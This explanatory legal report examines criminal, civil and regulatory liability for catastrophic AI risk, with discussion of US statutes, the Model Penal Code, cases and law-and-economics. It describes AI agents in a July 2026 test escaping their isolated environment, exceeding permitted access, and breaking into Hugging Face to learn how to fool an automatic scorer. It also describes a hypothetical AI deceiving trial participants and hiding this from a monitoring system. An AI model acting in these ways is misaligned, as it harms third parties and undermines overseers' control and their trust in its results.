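# Criminal liability for individuals whose work could contribute to catastrophic AI risk

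## What would it mean to make AI developers criminally liable for catastrophic risk?

Criminal liability for catastrophic AI risk would mean that a person who helps build a sufficiently dangerous AI system could go to prison for it, under some proposals even before the system has hurt anyone. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system, misused or out of human control, causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. For example, a terrorist group might use a model to help make a pathogen, or a system might pursue a goal its makers never intended and resist their attempts to shut it down. Experts disagree widely about how likely either is. Much of the argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks, although legal drafts vary in how they define the word.

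Only a few organisations, known as frontier developers, build the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the best-known American ones, and China has several. But many people contribute to each model. Executives set budgets and decide what to release and when. Researchers work out how to train the model, and engineers keep the training running. Investors fund the work. Chipmakers sell the hardware, and cloud companies rent out the data centres that hold it, often without knowing much about what their customers are training. Any criminal law in this area has to cover some of these people and exclude the rest.

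### The July 2026 incident

The current debate took off after a test went wrong in July 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The models ran as agents, meaning they planned and carried out long tasks by themselves using software tools. They had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products and ran in a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out of it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED explained that staff had told the models to hack, but nobody had told them to break into another company.

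OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the week of the attack. They counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 that went on to join the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers to the test by cheating, and went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer into accepting those answers as honest. Press accounts had mostly described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers.

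OpenAI did not notice the attack, which peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face shut it down without OpenAI's help and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of its data. OpenAI did not find evidence that the intruder was its own agents until 20 July, and it said so publicly a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a security alert on 27 June, after which on-call staff decided that the test could continue. A month before that alert, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission.

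The damage was tiny by the standards of catastrophic risk. The agents copied four private code repositories and obtained some credentials and internal data. People were alarmed because a leading developer had lost control of its own systems for days without knowing it. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also broken into outside systems during tests.

Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, considers a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. On 3 August a coalition of 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and stop such tests until it could show that it had them under control (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Three weeks later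 the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena. By then OpenAI had said that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems (Reuters, *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). In early September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar cited the incident when they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that includes prison terms.

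California went furthest in court. On 16 November its attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and was therefore a "public nuisance" under state law. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

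None of these steps is a criminal charge, although a human hacker who had done what the agents did would face several. The reason lies in what a crime consists of.

### The parts of a crime

Suppose a mechanic tells a delivery driver that his brakes are failing. The driver sets out anyway, cannot stop while going down a steep street, and kills a pedestrian. To convict him of manslaughter, a prosecutor has to prove several things, each beyond reasonable doubt.

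A crime requires an act, which here is the driving. A failure to act can also count, but usually only when the person has a legal duty to act, such as a parent's duty to feed their child.

There must also, as a rule, be a guilty state of mind, or mental element. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that society mostly reserves criminal punishment for people who did something forbidden deliberately, though with exceptions. In practice the law works with a scale:

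- *Intention*: the driver aimed the van at the pedestrian.
- *Knowledge*: he did not want to hit anyone, but he was practically certain that he would.
- *Recklessness*: he consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. He heard the mechanic, understood, and drove.
- *Negligence*: he had not had the brakes looked at for years and never gave them a thought, though any careful driver would have.

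Strict liability sits below all of these because it requires no proof of a guilty state of mind or of carelessness. Many countries treat speeding this way, so a driver who sincerely believed he was under the limit is still fined.

The prosecutor must also prove causation. This means showing that the pedestrian would have lived if the driver had stayed at home, and that no other event took over as the real cause, such as a second driver deliberately ramming the van into the crowd. The driver may still have a defence if a man with a gun forced him to drive, or if he was taking a dying passenger to hospital and had no other way to get there.

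In the July incident, the agents did the breaking in, but an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be convicted. The criminal act would have to be something that people did, such as starting the test with weaker safeguards or letting it run on. A prosecutor would probably have to argue recklessness, because there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley used that word about the decisions of OpenAI's leadership, but a senator can use it to mean simply that someone was very careless. A criminal court would need to find that a particular person saw the risk and went ahead. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Even if that is right, it supports only a claim of negligence, because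 it concerns what a careful company would have seen coming.

The alert of 27 June is the nearest thing in the story to the mechanic's warning, but it went to on-call staff, and an executive did not necessarily know what they knew. In *AI Gone Rogue*, a client alert from an American law firm, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) point out that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when the intruder is an AI system. They still think a recklessness case is plausible, and they advise companies to write down their risk assessment before relaxing any safeguard, because such a record can be an effective defence.

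### Punishing the harm or punishing the danger

Manslaughter is a result offence, which means it is committed only if harm occurs. If the same driver had reached the bottom of the hill without hitting anyone, he would not be guilty of manslaughter, but he could still be guilty of reckless driving. Reckless driving is an endangerment offence, which means the crime is creating a danger, whether or not harm follows.

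For most crimes, this distinction affects the length of the sentence. It matters more for catastrophic AI risk, because a result offence would let prosecutors act only after the mass deaths or the loss of control, when there might be no functioning court to hear the case. A law meant to prevent the catastrophe therefore has to criminalise endangerment or ban building certain systems outright.

The danger from an AI model would be harder to prove in court than the danger from a worn brake pad. A mechanic can measure the pad, and everyone agrees roughly what happens when it wears through. Nobody has a comparable measurement for the chance that a particular AI model will escape control and kill people. A jury would hear conflicting expert testimony about an event that has never happened.

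### Prosecutions, lawsuits and fines

Suppose the driver worked for a delivery firm that had put off repairs to save money. A prosecutor could charge the driver, the manager who cancelled the repairs, the firm, or all three. In the United States, as Slabe explains, a company is liable for crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit. In England, a company's liability depends mainly on what its senior managers did. A company cannot go to prison, but a court can fine it, put it on supervised probation, or order it to withdraw a product.

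Just Security uses two cases about cars to show how high the bar is for convicting the makers of a technology. Indiana prosecuted the Ford Motor Company for reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Ford Pinto killed three people. Prosecutors argued that Ford's executives knew about the design flaw and disregarded it to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. Decades later, a self-driving car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors declined to charge the company or its engineers, and instead charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. The Tempe case also shows that individual liability can fall on junior workers rather than executives.

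Criminal law is only one of the tools available. The pedestrian's family could sue the driver and the firm for damages, which an insurer might well pay. They would generally need to show only that their version is more likely than not. A transport authority could also impose an administrative fine on the firm for skipping an inspection, even if its brakes were in perfect order. California's suit against OpenAI is a civil case too, although a government brought it. If the state wins, OpenAI may lose money and have to change how it works, but nobody will get a criminal record.

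People who favour criminal law, such as Slabe, argue that damages move money between two parties without marking the conduct as wrong, whereas a conviction condemns it in public. But Slabe wants that condemnation to fall on the company, through an offence of failing to prevent harm, and would acquit any developer that can prove it took reasonable precautions. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would instead make developers pay damages for the harm their systems cause, however careful they had been. So someone can support much harsher law for AI companies without wanting to imprison anyone.

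### Rules for persons and rules for states

The laws discussed so far are ones a state applies to people and companies within its reach. International agreements mostly bind states instead. If two countries that share a mountain road sign a treaty to keep unsafe lorries off it, and one then stops inspecting lorries, that country's government has broken the treaty. A driver with bad brakes has not, because he never signed it. The other country can demand that the government resume inspections and make good the damage, and may retaliate if it refuses. This is called state responsibility. It makes the state, rather than any person, liable for breaking international law, so no one goes to prison for it.

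The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, consists mainly of promises between states. A proposal to prosecute individual AI developers therefore departs from the nuclear model that people often cite for AI.

A treaty between governments does not by itself stop a private company, and frontier developers are mostly private companies. A domestic criminal law does apply to the company's staff, but mostly only within the country's borders, and only if the state is willing to prosecute. A government that is sponsoring the dangerous project is unlikely to do so. Some treaties, known as suppression treaties, try to close these gaps by obliging each member state to make certain conduct a crime under its own law and to prosecute or extradite suspects.

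### Three answers

Criminal law could take the place of international agreements. A legislature can pass a criminal statute without waiting for a rival power to agree, and a researcher has more reason to fear twenty years in prison than a government has to fear a diplomatic protest. Since so few countries host frontier developers, a handful of national bans might cover most frontier development. But each country would have to act without any assurance that the others would, and a ban in only one of them could move the work elsewhere.

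Another answer, reflected in the Sanders and Casar bill, is that criminal law should supplement such agreements. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would allow prison terms of up to 20 years, which its sponsors liken to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and would direct the United States to pursue international agreements against superintelligence. On this view, criminal law would apply to citizens the same ban that a treaty applies to their governments. Supporters still have to show that the threat of prison would achieve something that licences, inspections and large fines would not.

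The remaining answer is that there should be no such criminal law, a view people hold for different reasons. Some doubt the danger is real. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* mentions critics who see talk of doom as another form of hype for the AI industry and want society to focus on the technology's effects on a human scale. Others take the danger seriously but would rather regulate developers, sue them, or prosecute the company instead of its staff. Still others object to any ban, criminal or not, because it would prevent useful work. Even Slabe, who wants a new crime, worries that convicting careful developers alongside negligent ones would deter valuable research. A clear demonstration that a model could cause mass death might persuade people who think the risk is hype, but not those who already accept the risk and think prison is the wrong response.

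## Is it already a crime to build AI that might kill many people?

No state or federal statute in the United States makes building a dangerous AI model a crime in itself. A prosecutor would have to charge the builder under offences that legislatures wrote with fires, guns and leaking chemicals in mind. Some of these offences are worded broadly enough to cover training a model, but such a case would be very unusual, and a court might well dismiss it.

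### Endangerment and catastrophe offences

The closest fit is in the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Section 211.2 defines the general offence of reckless endangerment, a misdemeanour, as recklessly doing something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". Section 220.2 covers people who cause a catastrophe, recklessly create the risk of one, or fail to prevent one when they had a duty to or had helped create the danger.

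The Code has no force until a state enacts it, and states have adopted different parts of it. California, home to most of the American frontier developers, has no general offence of reckless endangerment. Pennsylvania has nearly all of the Code's offences of this kind. Its catastrophe statute, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 3302*, covers explosions, fires, floods, collapsing buildings, poison gas, radioactive material and "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". A person commits the lesser offence of risking a catastrophe by recklessly creating that risk "in the employment of fire, explosives or other dangerous means" from the same list.

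A separate section (LegalFix, *Section 3303*, 2019) punishes anyone who knowingly or recklessly fails to take reasonable measures against a catastrophe, if they could have done so without substantial risk to themselves. It applies to people with a legal duty to act and to anyone who "did or assented to the act causing or threatening the catastrophe", and an executive who signs off on a project has assented to it.

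| Pennsylvania offence | Mental element | Must the harm occur? | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless endangerment | Recklessness | No | 2 years |
| Risking a catastrophe | Recklessness | No | 7 years |
| Failing to prevent a catastrophe | Knowledge or recklessness | Probably not | 2 years |
| Causing a catastrophe | Recklessness | Yes | 10 years |
| Causing a catastrophe | Intention or knowledge | Yes | 20 years |

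Risking a catastrophe is the offence that matters most here, because a prosecutor can charge it before anyone dies. ELR's *Commonwealth v. Scatena* (1985), a case summary from an environmental law reporter, describes a Pennsylvania case in which the defendants discharged large quantities of hazardous waste into an abandoned mine that drained into a major public water supply. The court upheld their convictions. The prosecution had to show only that they had created a risk of widespread injury or damage, and it made no difference that the government had contained much of the pollution. By the same logic, an AI company could not defend itself by saying that someone else had shut its agents down in time.

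### A chief executive approves a training run

Suppose the chief executive of a frontier developer has said publicly that AI has a 10% chance of killing most of humanity. She then approves a plan to train her company's most capable model yet at a data centre in Pennsylvania. The model turns out to be harmless, but a prosecutor charges her with risking a catastrophe.

Some AI executives have said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog in February 2015 that a superhuman machine could wipe people out without being evil, because it was pursuing some other goal and did not much care about them. In an interview that year he said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", though there would be great companies in the meantime. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a civil suit against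 OpenAI and Altman, quotes both remarks. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said on a podcast in October 2023 that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation might be between 10 and 25%. In March 2024 Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, put the chance of AI ending humanity at about 10 or 20%.

To convict the executive, a jury would have to find that she consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and that doing so was a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would have behaved in her position.

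Her lawyers would first argue that the 10% isn't the risk from her own training run. Amodei's figure was for AI as a whole, and it covered people misusing AI and nations fighting over it as well as models going wrong. Suppose the executive's 10% likewise covers everything the industry will do over the next decade, and that this will involve 1,000 training runs like hers, each adding equally to the risk. Her own run then carries a risk of about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. That is roughly the average American's chance of dying in a road crash in a given year, and the law allows driving despite that risk.

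The prosecution would reply that an AI catastrophe would kill billions of people, far more than a car crash. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people is 800,000 expected deaths. Recklessness under the Code depends on the "nature and degree" of the risk, which suggests that a jury may weigh how bad the outcome would be as well as how likely it is. But courts have rarely had to decide how small a probability can be and still count as substantial, and a judge may well be reluctant to let a jury convict someone based on a calculation of expected deaths.

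Whether the risk was "unjustifiable" would be even harder to settle. Surgeons and bridge builders knowingly risk other people's lives, and the law allows it because the work is worth the risk. The executive would point to new medicines and scientific discoveries, and to governments that knew about the warnings and bought her models anyway. Her best argument, though, would be that if her rivals are going to build the same thing with fewer precautions, her staying at the frontier may lower the total risk, even if her own training run adds to it. This is better than a speeding driver's excuse that everyone else was speeding, because she claims her actions reduced the danger.

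A prosecutor could dispute the factual claim, since her participation may also make the others go faster. The Code also limits the defence of choosing the lesser of two evils. A defendant cannot use it in a prosecution for recklessness if she was reckless or negligent in creating the situation that forced the choice. An executive who helped start the race might therefore lose the defence, while one who joined late might keep it.

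The executive's public statement about the risk proves that she knew of a danger from AI in general, but not that she "consciously" disregarded it. If she paid for safety research and tested the model at each stage, she can say that she did the opposite. Evidence about particular decisions would probably hurt her more than any risk estimate she gave on a podcast. For instance, the Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI gave its model GPT-4o one week of safety evaluation when it needed months, and that Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time. If a jury believed something like that about a model with catastrophic capabilities, the executive's public warnings would hurt her defense, because she could not claim that she had failed to see why testing mattered.

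Awkwardly, this would make an executive who warned the public easier to convict than one who believed in the same 10% risk but never mentioned it.

A charge of reckless endangerment would raise a different problem, which is proving that the danger was real. Pennsylvania courts require that someone was actually in danger, so pointing an unloaded gun at a person is not enough. It is harder to check whether a finished model is dangerous than whether a gun is loaded.

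### Is software a "dangerous means"?

Even if a jury found her reckless, it would have to decide whether she had employed one of the "dangerous means" on Pennsylvania's list. On a literal reading she could have, because the list ends with any other means of causing potentially widespread injury, and a model that can help make a pathogen or shut down hospitals fits those words.

The defence would invoke a rule of interpretation under which a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things similar to those before it. Fire, floods and poison gas all injure people physically and directly, while software does so only through something else, such as a laboratory or a power grid. Courts also tend to resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, because people are entitled to know in advance what could send them to prison. Finally, a company that is still training a model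 has arguably not employed it for anything yet.

Other states' laws leave less room for argument. Maine Legislature's *Causing a catastrophe* covers only the release of toxins, bacteria, viruses or a similar "force or substance" that is dangerous to human life. That would include releasing a virus designed with an AI model's help, but almost certainly not releasing the model itself. The offence also requires that the catastrophe happen.

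### Public nuisance and criminal negligence

Public nuisance is broader and much weaker. It means, roughly, interfering with the health, safety or comfort of the community at large. California is suing OpenAI for it in civil court over the July 2026 incident, but in many states it is also a minor crime. Florida's law, which dates from 1832 and appears in the Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023), covers nuisances that "injure the health of the citizens in general", annoy the community or corrupt public morals. For an ordinary nuisance, the statute provides only for a fine, usually at most $500 for a misdemeanour of this degree. Florida relies on the same section in its civil suit against OpenAI, where a court order to stop the conduct would matter far more than the fine.

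Canada's Criminal Code gives prosecutors broader grounds for a charge. A person is criminally negligent if they show "wanton or reckless disregard for the lives or safety of other persons", either by acting or by failing to do something they had a legal duty to do. Prosecutors must prove that the conduct was a marked and substantial departure from what a reasonable person would have done, but not that the defendant saw the danger. Since 2004, anyone who directs other people's work has also had a legal duty under the Code to take reasonable steps to prevent that work from causing bodily harm to the public. There is no obvious reason this would exclude the head of an AI company.

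Criminal negligence in Canada carries a maximum sentence of life if someone dies. But if nobody is hurt, it isn't an offence, and the prosecutor has to charge common nuisance instead. That offence covers people who endanger the public's lives or safety through an unlawful act or a breach of legal duty, and it carries up to two years. So a Canadian executive who approved a training run that hurt nobody might be guilty of a crime, but a much less serious one than the law's language about wanton disregard suggests.

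### Dangers without a precedent

Someone who thinks an American prosecution could succeed would start with familiar crimes and avoid the word "superintelligence" for as long as possible. The law already punishes people who fire guns into the air, and it can punish a builder who uses bad materials in a bridge. They would argue that a company does something similar when it is careless about a system on which many lives depend. The prosecution could then show that AI had already contributed to deaths, and compare the developer to the owner of a dangerous animal who lets it get loose.

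The comparison with animals comes from a real case in California. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two large dogs. On about 30 occasions, one or both of the dogs had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs. People warned Knoller to muzzle and train them. She admitted she was not strong enough to hold them, but kept walking them unmuzzled through her apartment building until they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. According to Just Security, the state's Supreme Court later held that the implied malice needed for murder requires awareness of endangering another person's life, "no more, and no less", so prosecutors did not have to show that Knoller thought a death was likely.

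AI companies have now had incidents of their own, so after July 2026 it is harder for an executive to claim that losing control of a model is purely theoretical.

However, Knoller's earlier incidents were of the same kind as the fatal one. American courts are used to stopping people from repeating conduct that has killed before, and they dislike speculating about what might kill for the first time. The case then depends on how the conduct is described, because many people have died from "releasing a product without enough testing" but none from "training a model that could take control away from humanity." A court could easily reason from a car chase to a boat chase, since both endanger passengers in much the same way, but an agent that broke into a software company is very different from an agent that causes mass death. A case like this could perhaps be won if judges and jurors already broadly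 accepted the danger, but its prospects today look poor.

The scientific evidence is much stronger for climate change than for catastrophic AI risk. The Allegheny Front's *Climate change attorneys say a Pa. statute could be used to prosecute* covers a law journal article that proposed using Pennsylvania's catastrophe statute against large emitters of carbon dioxide. Several lawyers thought it would be hard to persuade prosecutors to do so. A district attorney who will not bring that case is unlikely to bring a charge based on a chief executive's guess about the future.

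### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

The most advanced publicly known criminal investigation concerns deaths that have already happened. On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. Gold (2026), in *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT maker OpenAI*, reports that the accused, Phoenix Ikner, pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial in October 2026. A year after the shooting, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced that prosecutors had read Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT and would investigate whether OpenAI was criminally responsible. According to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026), Uthmeier alleged that ChatGPT gave specific advice on weapons, timing and location.

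The theory is complicity. Under Florida law, a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the one who carries it out. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier said, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). The state subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on users who threaten violence and on reporting crimes to the police. It also asked for organisation charts listing senior managers on three dates, including the day of the shooting, the latest of the three, which suggests some interest in who was in charge of what. OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy but told Fortune (2026) that it bore no responsibility and had proactively shared information with law enforcement.

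ChatGPT is not a person, though, so Florida has to find the guilty mind in the company or its staff. As Just Security explains, aiding and abetting generally requires that the defendant took a deliberate step to further the crime and wanted it to succeed. Two federal cases show how much this matters:

- *Backpage* ran a website full of prostitution advertisements. Its staff edited the advertisements to disguise what they were selling and coached customers on getting past the site's own moderators. Two officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted two others of conspiring to break a statute with a similar requirement of intent.
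- *FedEx* carried drugs for illegal online pharmacies, allegedly after repeated warnings from federal agencies. It gave them the same service as everyone else. The government dropped the case four days into the trial.

Based on what Florida has made public, OpenAI looks much more like FedEx. It offered one product to hundreds of millions of people, and nobody has suggested that anyone there wanted the shooting to happen. Prosecutors would need to find contrary evidence in the subpoenaed files or persuade a court to loosen the rule. They may also face a free-speech defence, like the one a victim's widow is already fighting in her civil case against the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

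The investigation was still open in September, when Rohrer (2026) reported in *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida* that the attorney general would push for new laws against such companies. This may mean he doubts the existing laws are enough, though he could have other reasons for wanting new ones. By the end of that month, Florida had announced no charges against OpenAI or its employees, and in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, Rohrer (2026) still described the criminal side as a probe into possible charges.

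Florida has been more aggressive in its civil suit, filed on 1 June, which names Altman personally. The Florida Attorney General alleges gross negligence amounting to "conscious disregard" for life and safety, and claims that the defendants released ChatGPT while aware that, by their own account, it could lead to human extinction. This is very close to the case against the imaginary executive, except that Florida does not have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt and Altman cannot go to prison if he loses.

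After a federal judge sent the suit back to state court (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), Florida asked in late September for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, quotes the state's argument that OpenAI's leaders had themselves called for restraint: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request. A judge who granted it would be accepting the developers' warnings as a reason to act. That would encourage prosecutors, but it would not settle whether the warnings prove a crime.

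### What the AI statutes punish

The main laws written specifically for frontier AI do not make building a dangerous model punishable by prison.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly addresses catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing such risks, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company that published an honest plan and followed it might not have broken the act even if its model killed thousands of people.

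New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including losing control of a model. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a model off the European market. But the fines are administrative and apply to the company, not to the executives whose decisions led to them.

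Italy has come closest to making unsafe AI development a crime in its own right. Law 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October 2025, immediately created an offence of spreading harmful deepfakes, punishable by one to five years in prison. It also authorised the government to create offences for failing to adopt or update safety measures when producing, marketing or professionally using AI systems, if the failure puts life, public safety or national security in concrete danger. Negligence would be enough, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that the defendant had seen the risk. These offences can be charged only once a decree creating them is in force. The government had twelve months to issue the decrees, and it is unclear whether it met that deadline.

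## Why punish individuals instead of suing or fining companies?

Existing AI statutes mostly provide for fines against companies, and people harmed by an AI system can sue. Advocates of imprisoning executives or researchers therefore have to explain what prison would achieve that fines and lawsuits against companies would not. Their usual argument starts with the fact that fines and lawsuits can take no more than a company owns.

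### Harms too large to pay for

The threat of damages is supposed to make companies careful. A company that always has to pay for the harm it causes will go ahead with a project only when the benefit to the company is greater than the expected harm, meaning the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. In *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (2003), the legal economist Steven Shavell shows that damages have this effect only if the company has enough assets to pay them.

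An AI catastrophe could cost far more than any developer has. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that damages give a company no financial reason to guard against the part of a harm that exceeds its own value. Judges also sometimes limit liability for enormous harms because they think full liability would be unfair, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody alive to bring a lawsuit.

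Suppose a project would earn a company $20 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, five times what the project would earn, so the project isn't worth the risk to society. But the company has $1 trillion in assets and can't lose more than that, so its expected liability is only $10 billion. The company therefore expects to come out $10 billion ahead and proceeds.

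A smaller company would have an even lower expected liability. If it owned $50 billion, the figure would be $500 million. A large company might limit its liability in a similar way by running the project through a subsidiary with few assets, unless a court made the parent company pay.

Some executives are probably more careful because a large enough catastrophe would kill them too. But an executive who weighs only her own life will still take risks that are far too large for everyone else, and one who is sure that her model is safe won't hold back at all. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that relying on damages could favour overconfident executives, since the companies keenest to release a model may be the ones that most underestimate its dangers.

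### Penalties for the act

Shavell's work suggests an alternative to prison. The state could charge the company $100 billion, the expected harm, for starting the project, whether or not anything went wrong. The company can't pay for a $10 trillion disaster, but it can pay $100 billion. With that charge, it would lose $80 billion on the project, so it wouldn't start.

Shavell (1985) argues in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* that a state should rely on fines as far as possible, and add prison only when the fine needed to deter someone is more than they own. Fines cost society very little because they only move money from one party to another, whereas prison uses up real resources. Prison is more likely to be needed when the offender stands to gain a lot or has a good chance of getting away with it, because the fine would then have to be larger.

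The chance of getting away with it makes a large difference to the example:

| Rule for the $1 trillion company | Expected penalty | Expected profit | Does it proceed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages after a catastrophe | $10 billion | $10 billion | Yes |
| $100 billion charge for starting, always enforced | $100 billion | −$80 billion | No |
| Loss of all assets for starting, enforced 1% of the time | $10 billion | $10 billion | Yes |

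If the state could take everything a company owned, a 2% chance of catching the larger company would be enough to wipe out its expected profit. For the company with $50 billion, the chance would have to be 40%. On these figures, the argument for prison is much stronger for small companies and secret projects than for the very large companies people usually have in mind.

A government may be unwilling to confiscate $1 trillion from a company whose project has hurt nobody, since that would ruin many employees and shareholders who had no say in the project. A prison sentence punishes the person who made the decision. A company can also reimburse an executive's fine, or pay her more to make up for the risk of one, but it can't serve her prison sentence.

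A personal penalty does not compensate victims. Prosecutors would also still need to know which projects carry the 1% risk, which Shavell notes is a disadvantage of punishing acts in general.

Prison is also a cruder tool than a charge. If the company cut the risk from 1% to 0.01%, the expected harm would fall to $1 billion, and so would the charge. The project would then be worth doing, so the charge would give the company a good reason to make it safer. Under a flat ban, its executives would still go to prison. The example also assumes that executives weigh their expected gains and losses, and whether the threat of prison changes what real executives do is an empirical question.

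### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil thinks damages can be mostly sufficient if legislatures or courts change how damages work. He would hold developers liable even when they are careful. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, for which the law already holds even careful people liable because these activities are "abnormally dangerous".

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, accepts that nobody could collect damages after a large enough catastrophe. So he would have courts award damages for that risk in smaller cases, when a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done much more. He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to find volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its supervisors and from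 another AI system monitoring it. The drug injures 100 people, causing each $100,000 of harm.

Ordinary damages would come to $10 million. But suppose the jury also finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so Weil would give each victim another $20 million in punitive damages. He would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities, so that they pay for the risk as soon as they deploy a model.

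Suing companies has advantages over criminal law. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove what an executive was thinking. The jury would estimate the risk after seeing how the system failed, which is easier than estimating it in advance. Developers would also have a reason to look for new safety methods, not just follow the accepted ones.

The legal obstacles are considerable. American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to approve awards that are a large multiple of the ordinary damages. In Weil's example, the multiple is 200. He replies that legislatures could change these rules, and that state courts can drop the recklessness requirement.

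A more basic problem is that the scheme depends on near misses, which Weil acknowledges. Suppose the $20 billion project has a 5% chance of producing a near miss that ends up in court. An award of the full $100 billion would then add $5 billion to the company's expected costs. The company already expected to lose $10 billion through a real catastrophe, so it would still expect to come out $5 billion ahead. If the chance of a near miss were only 0.5%, the court would have to award $2 trillion to remove the profit, twice what the company owns.

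Lawsuits also depend on someone choosing to sue. Hugging Face, the victim of the best-known near miss so far, chose to work with OpenAI instead. Developers might even respond to Weil's rule by eliminating the small failures and leaving the large risk unchanged. Weil acknowledges this possibility in a discussion under the forum post *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He would therefore base punitive damages on how closely the small harm is tied to the large one, so that developers would save little by fixing only the small one.

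Insurance would make a company pay for the risks it takes through its premiums, even if no disaster happened. But to cover the whole $10 trillion, an insurer would have to charge at least $100 billion, and no insurer could pay the claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers typically cap what they will pay, and may find risks like these impossible to insure.

### Fines and licences

People who favour prison often say that companies treat fines as a cost of doing business. Current maximum fines make this plausible. California's limit of $1 million per violation is 0.005% of the $20 billion the imaginary project would earn. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company with $200 billion in turnover could owe up to $6 billion, which is still only 30% of the project's earnings.

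Making a company give up its profits, as California wants a court to do to OpenAI, is a weak deterrent if the court underestimates those profits. Shavell gives the example of an act that earns $1,000 and does $1 million of harm. If the court estimates the gain at $950, the offender keeps $50 and has a reason to do it again, however great the harm.

But this argument mainly supports larger fines. It doesn't support convicting companies, since a convicted company usually just pays a fine too. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post written after the July 2026 incident, proposes making companies criminally liable for what their models do, while accepting that chief executives would rarely go to prison. A commenter reasonably asked what the point of criminal liability would then be.

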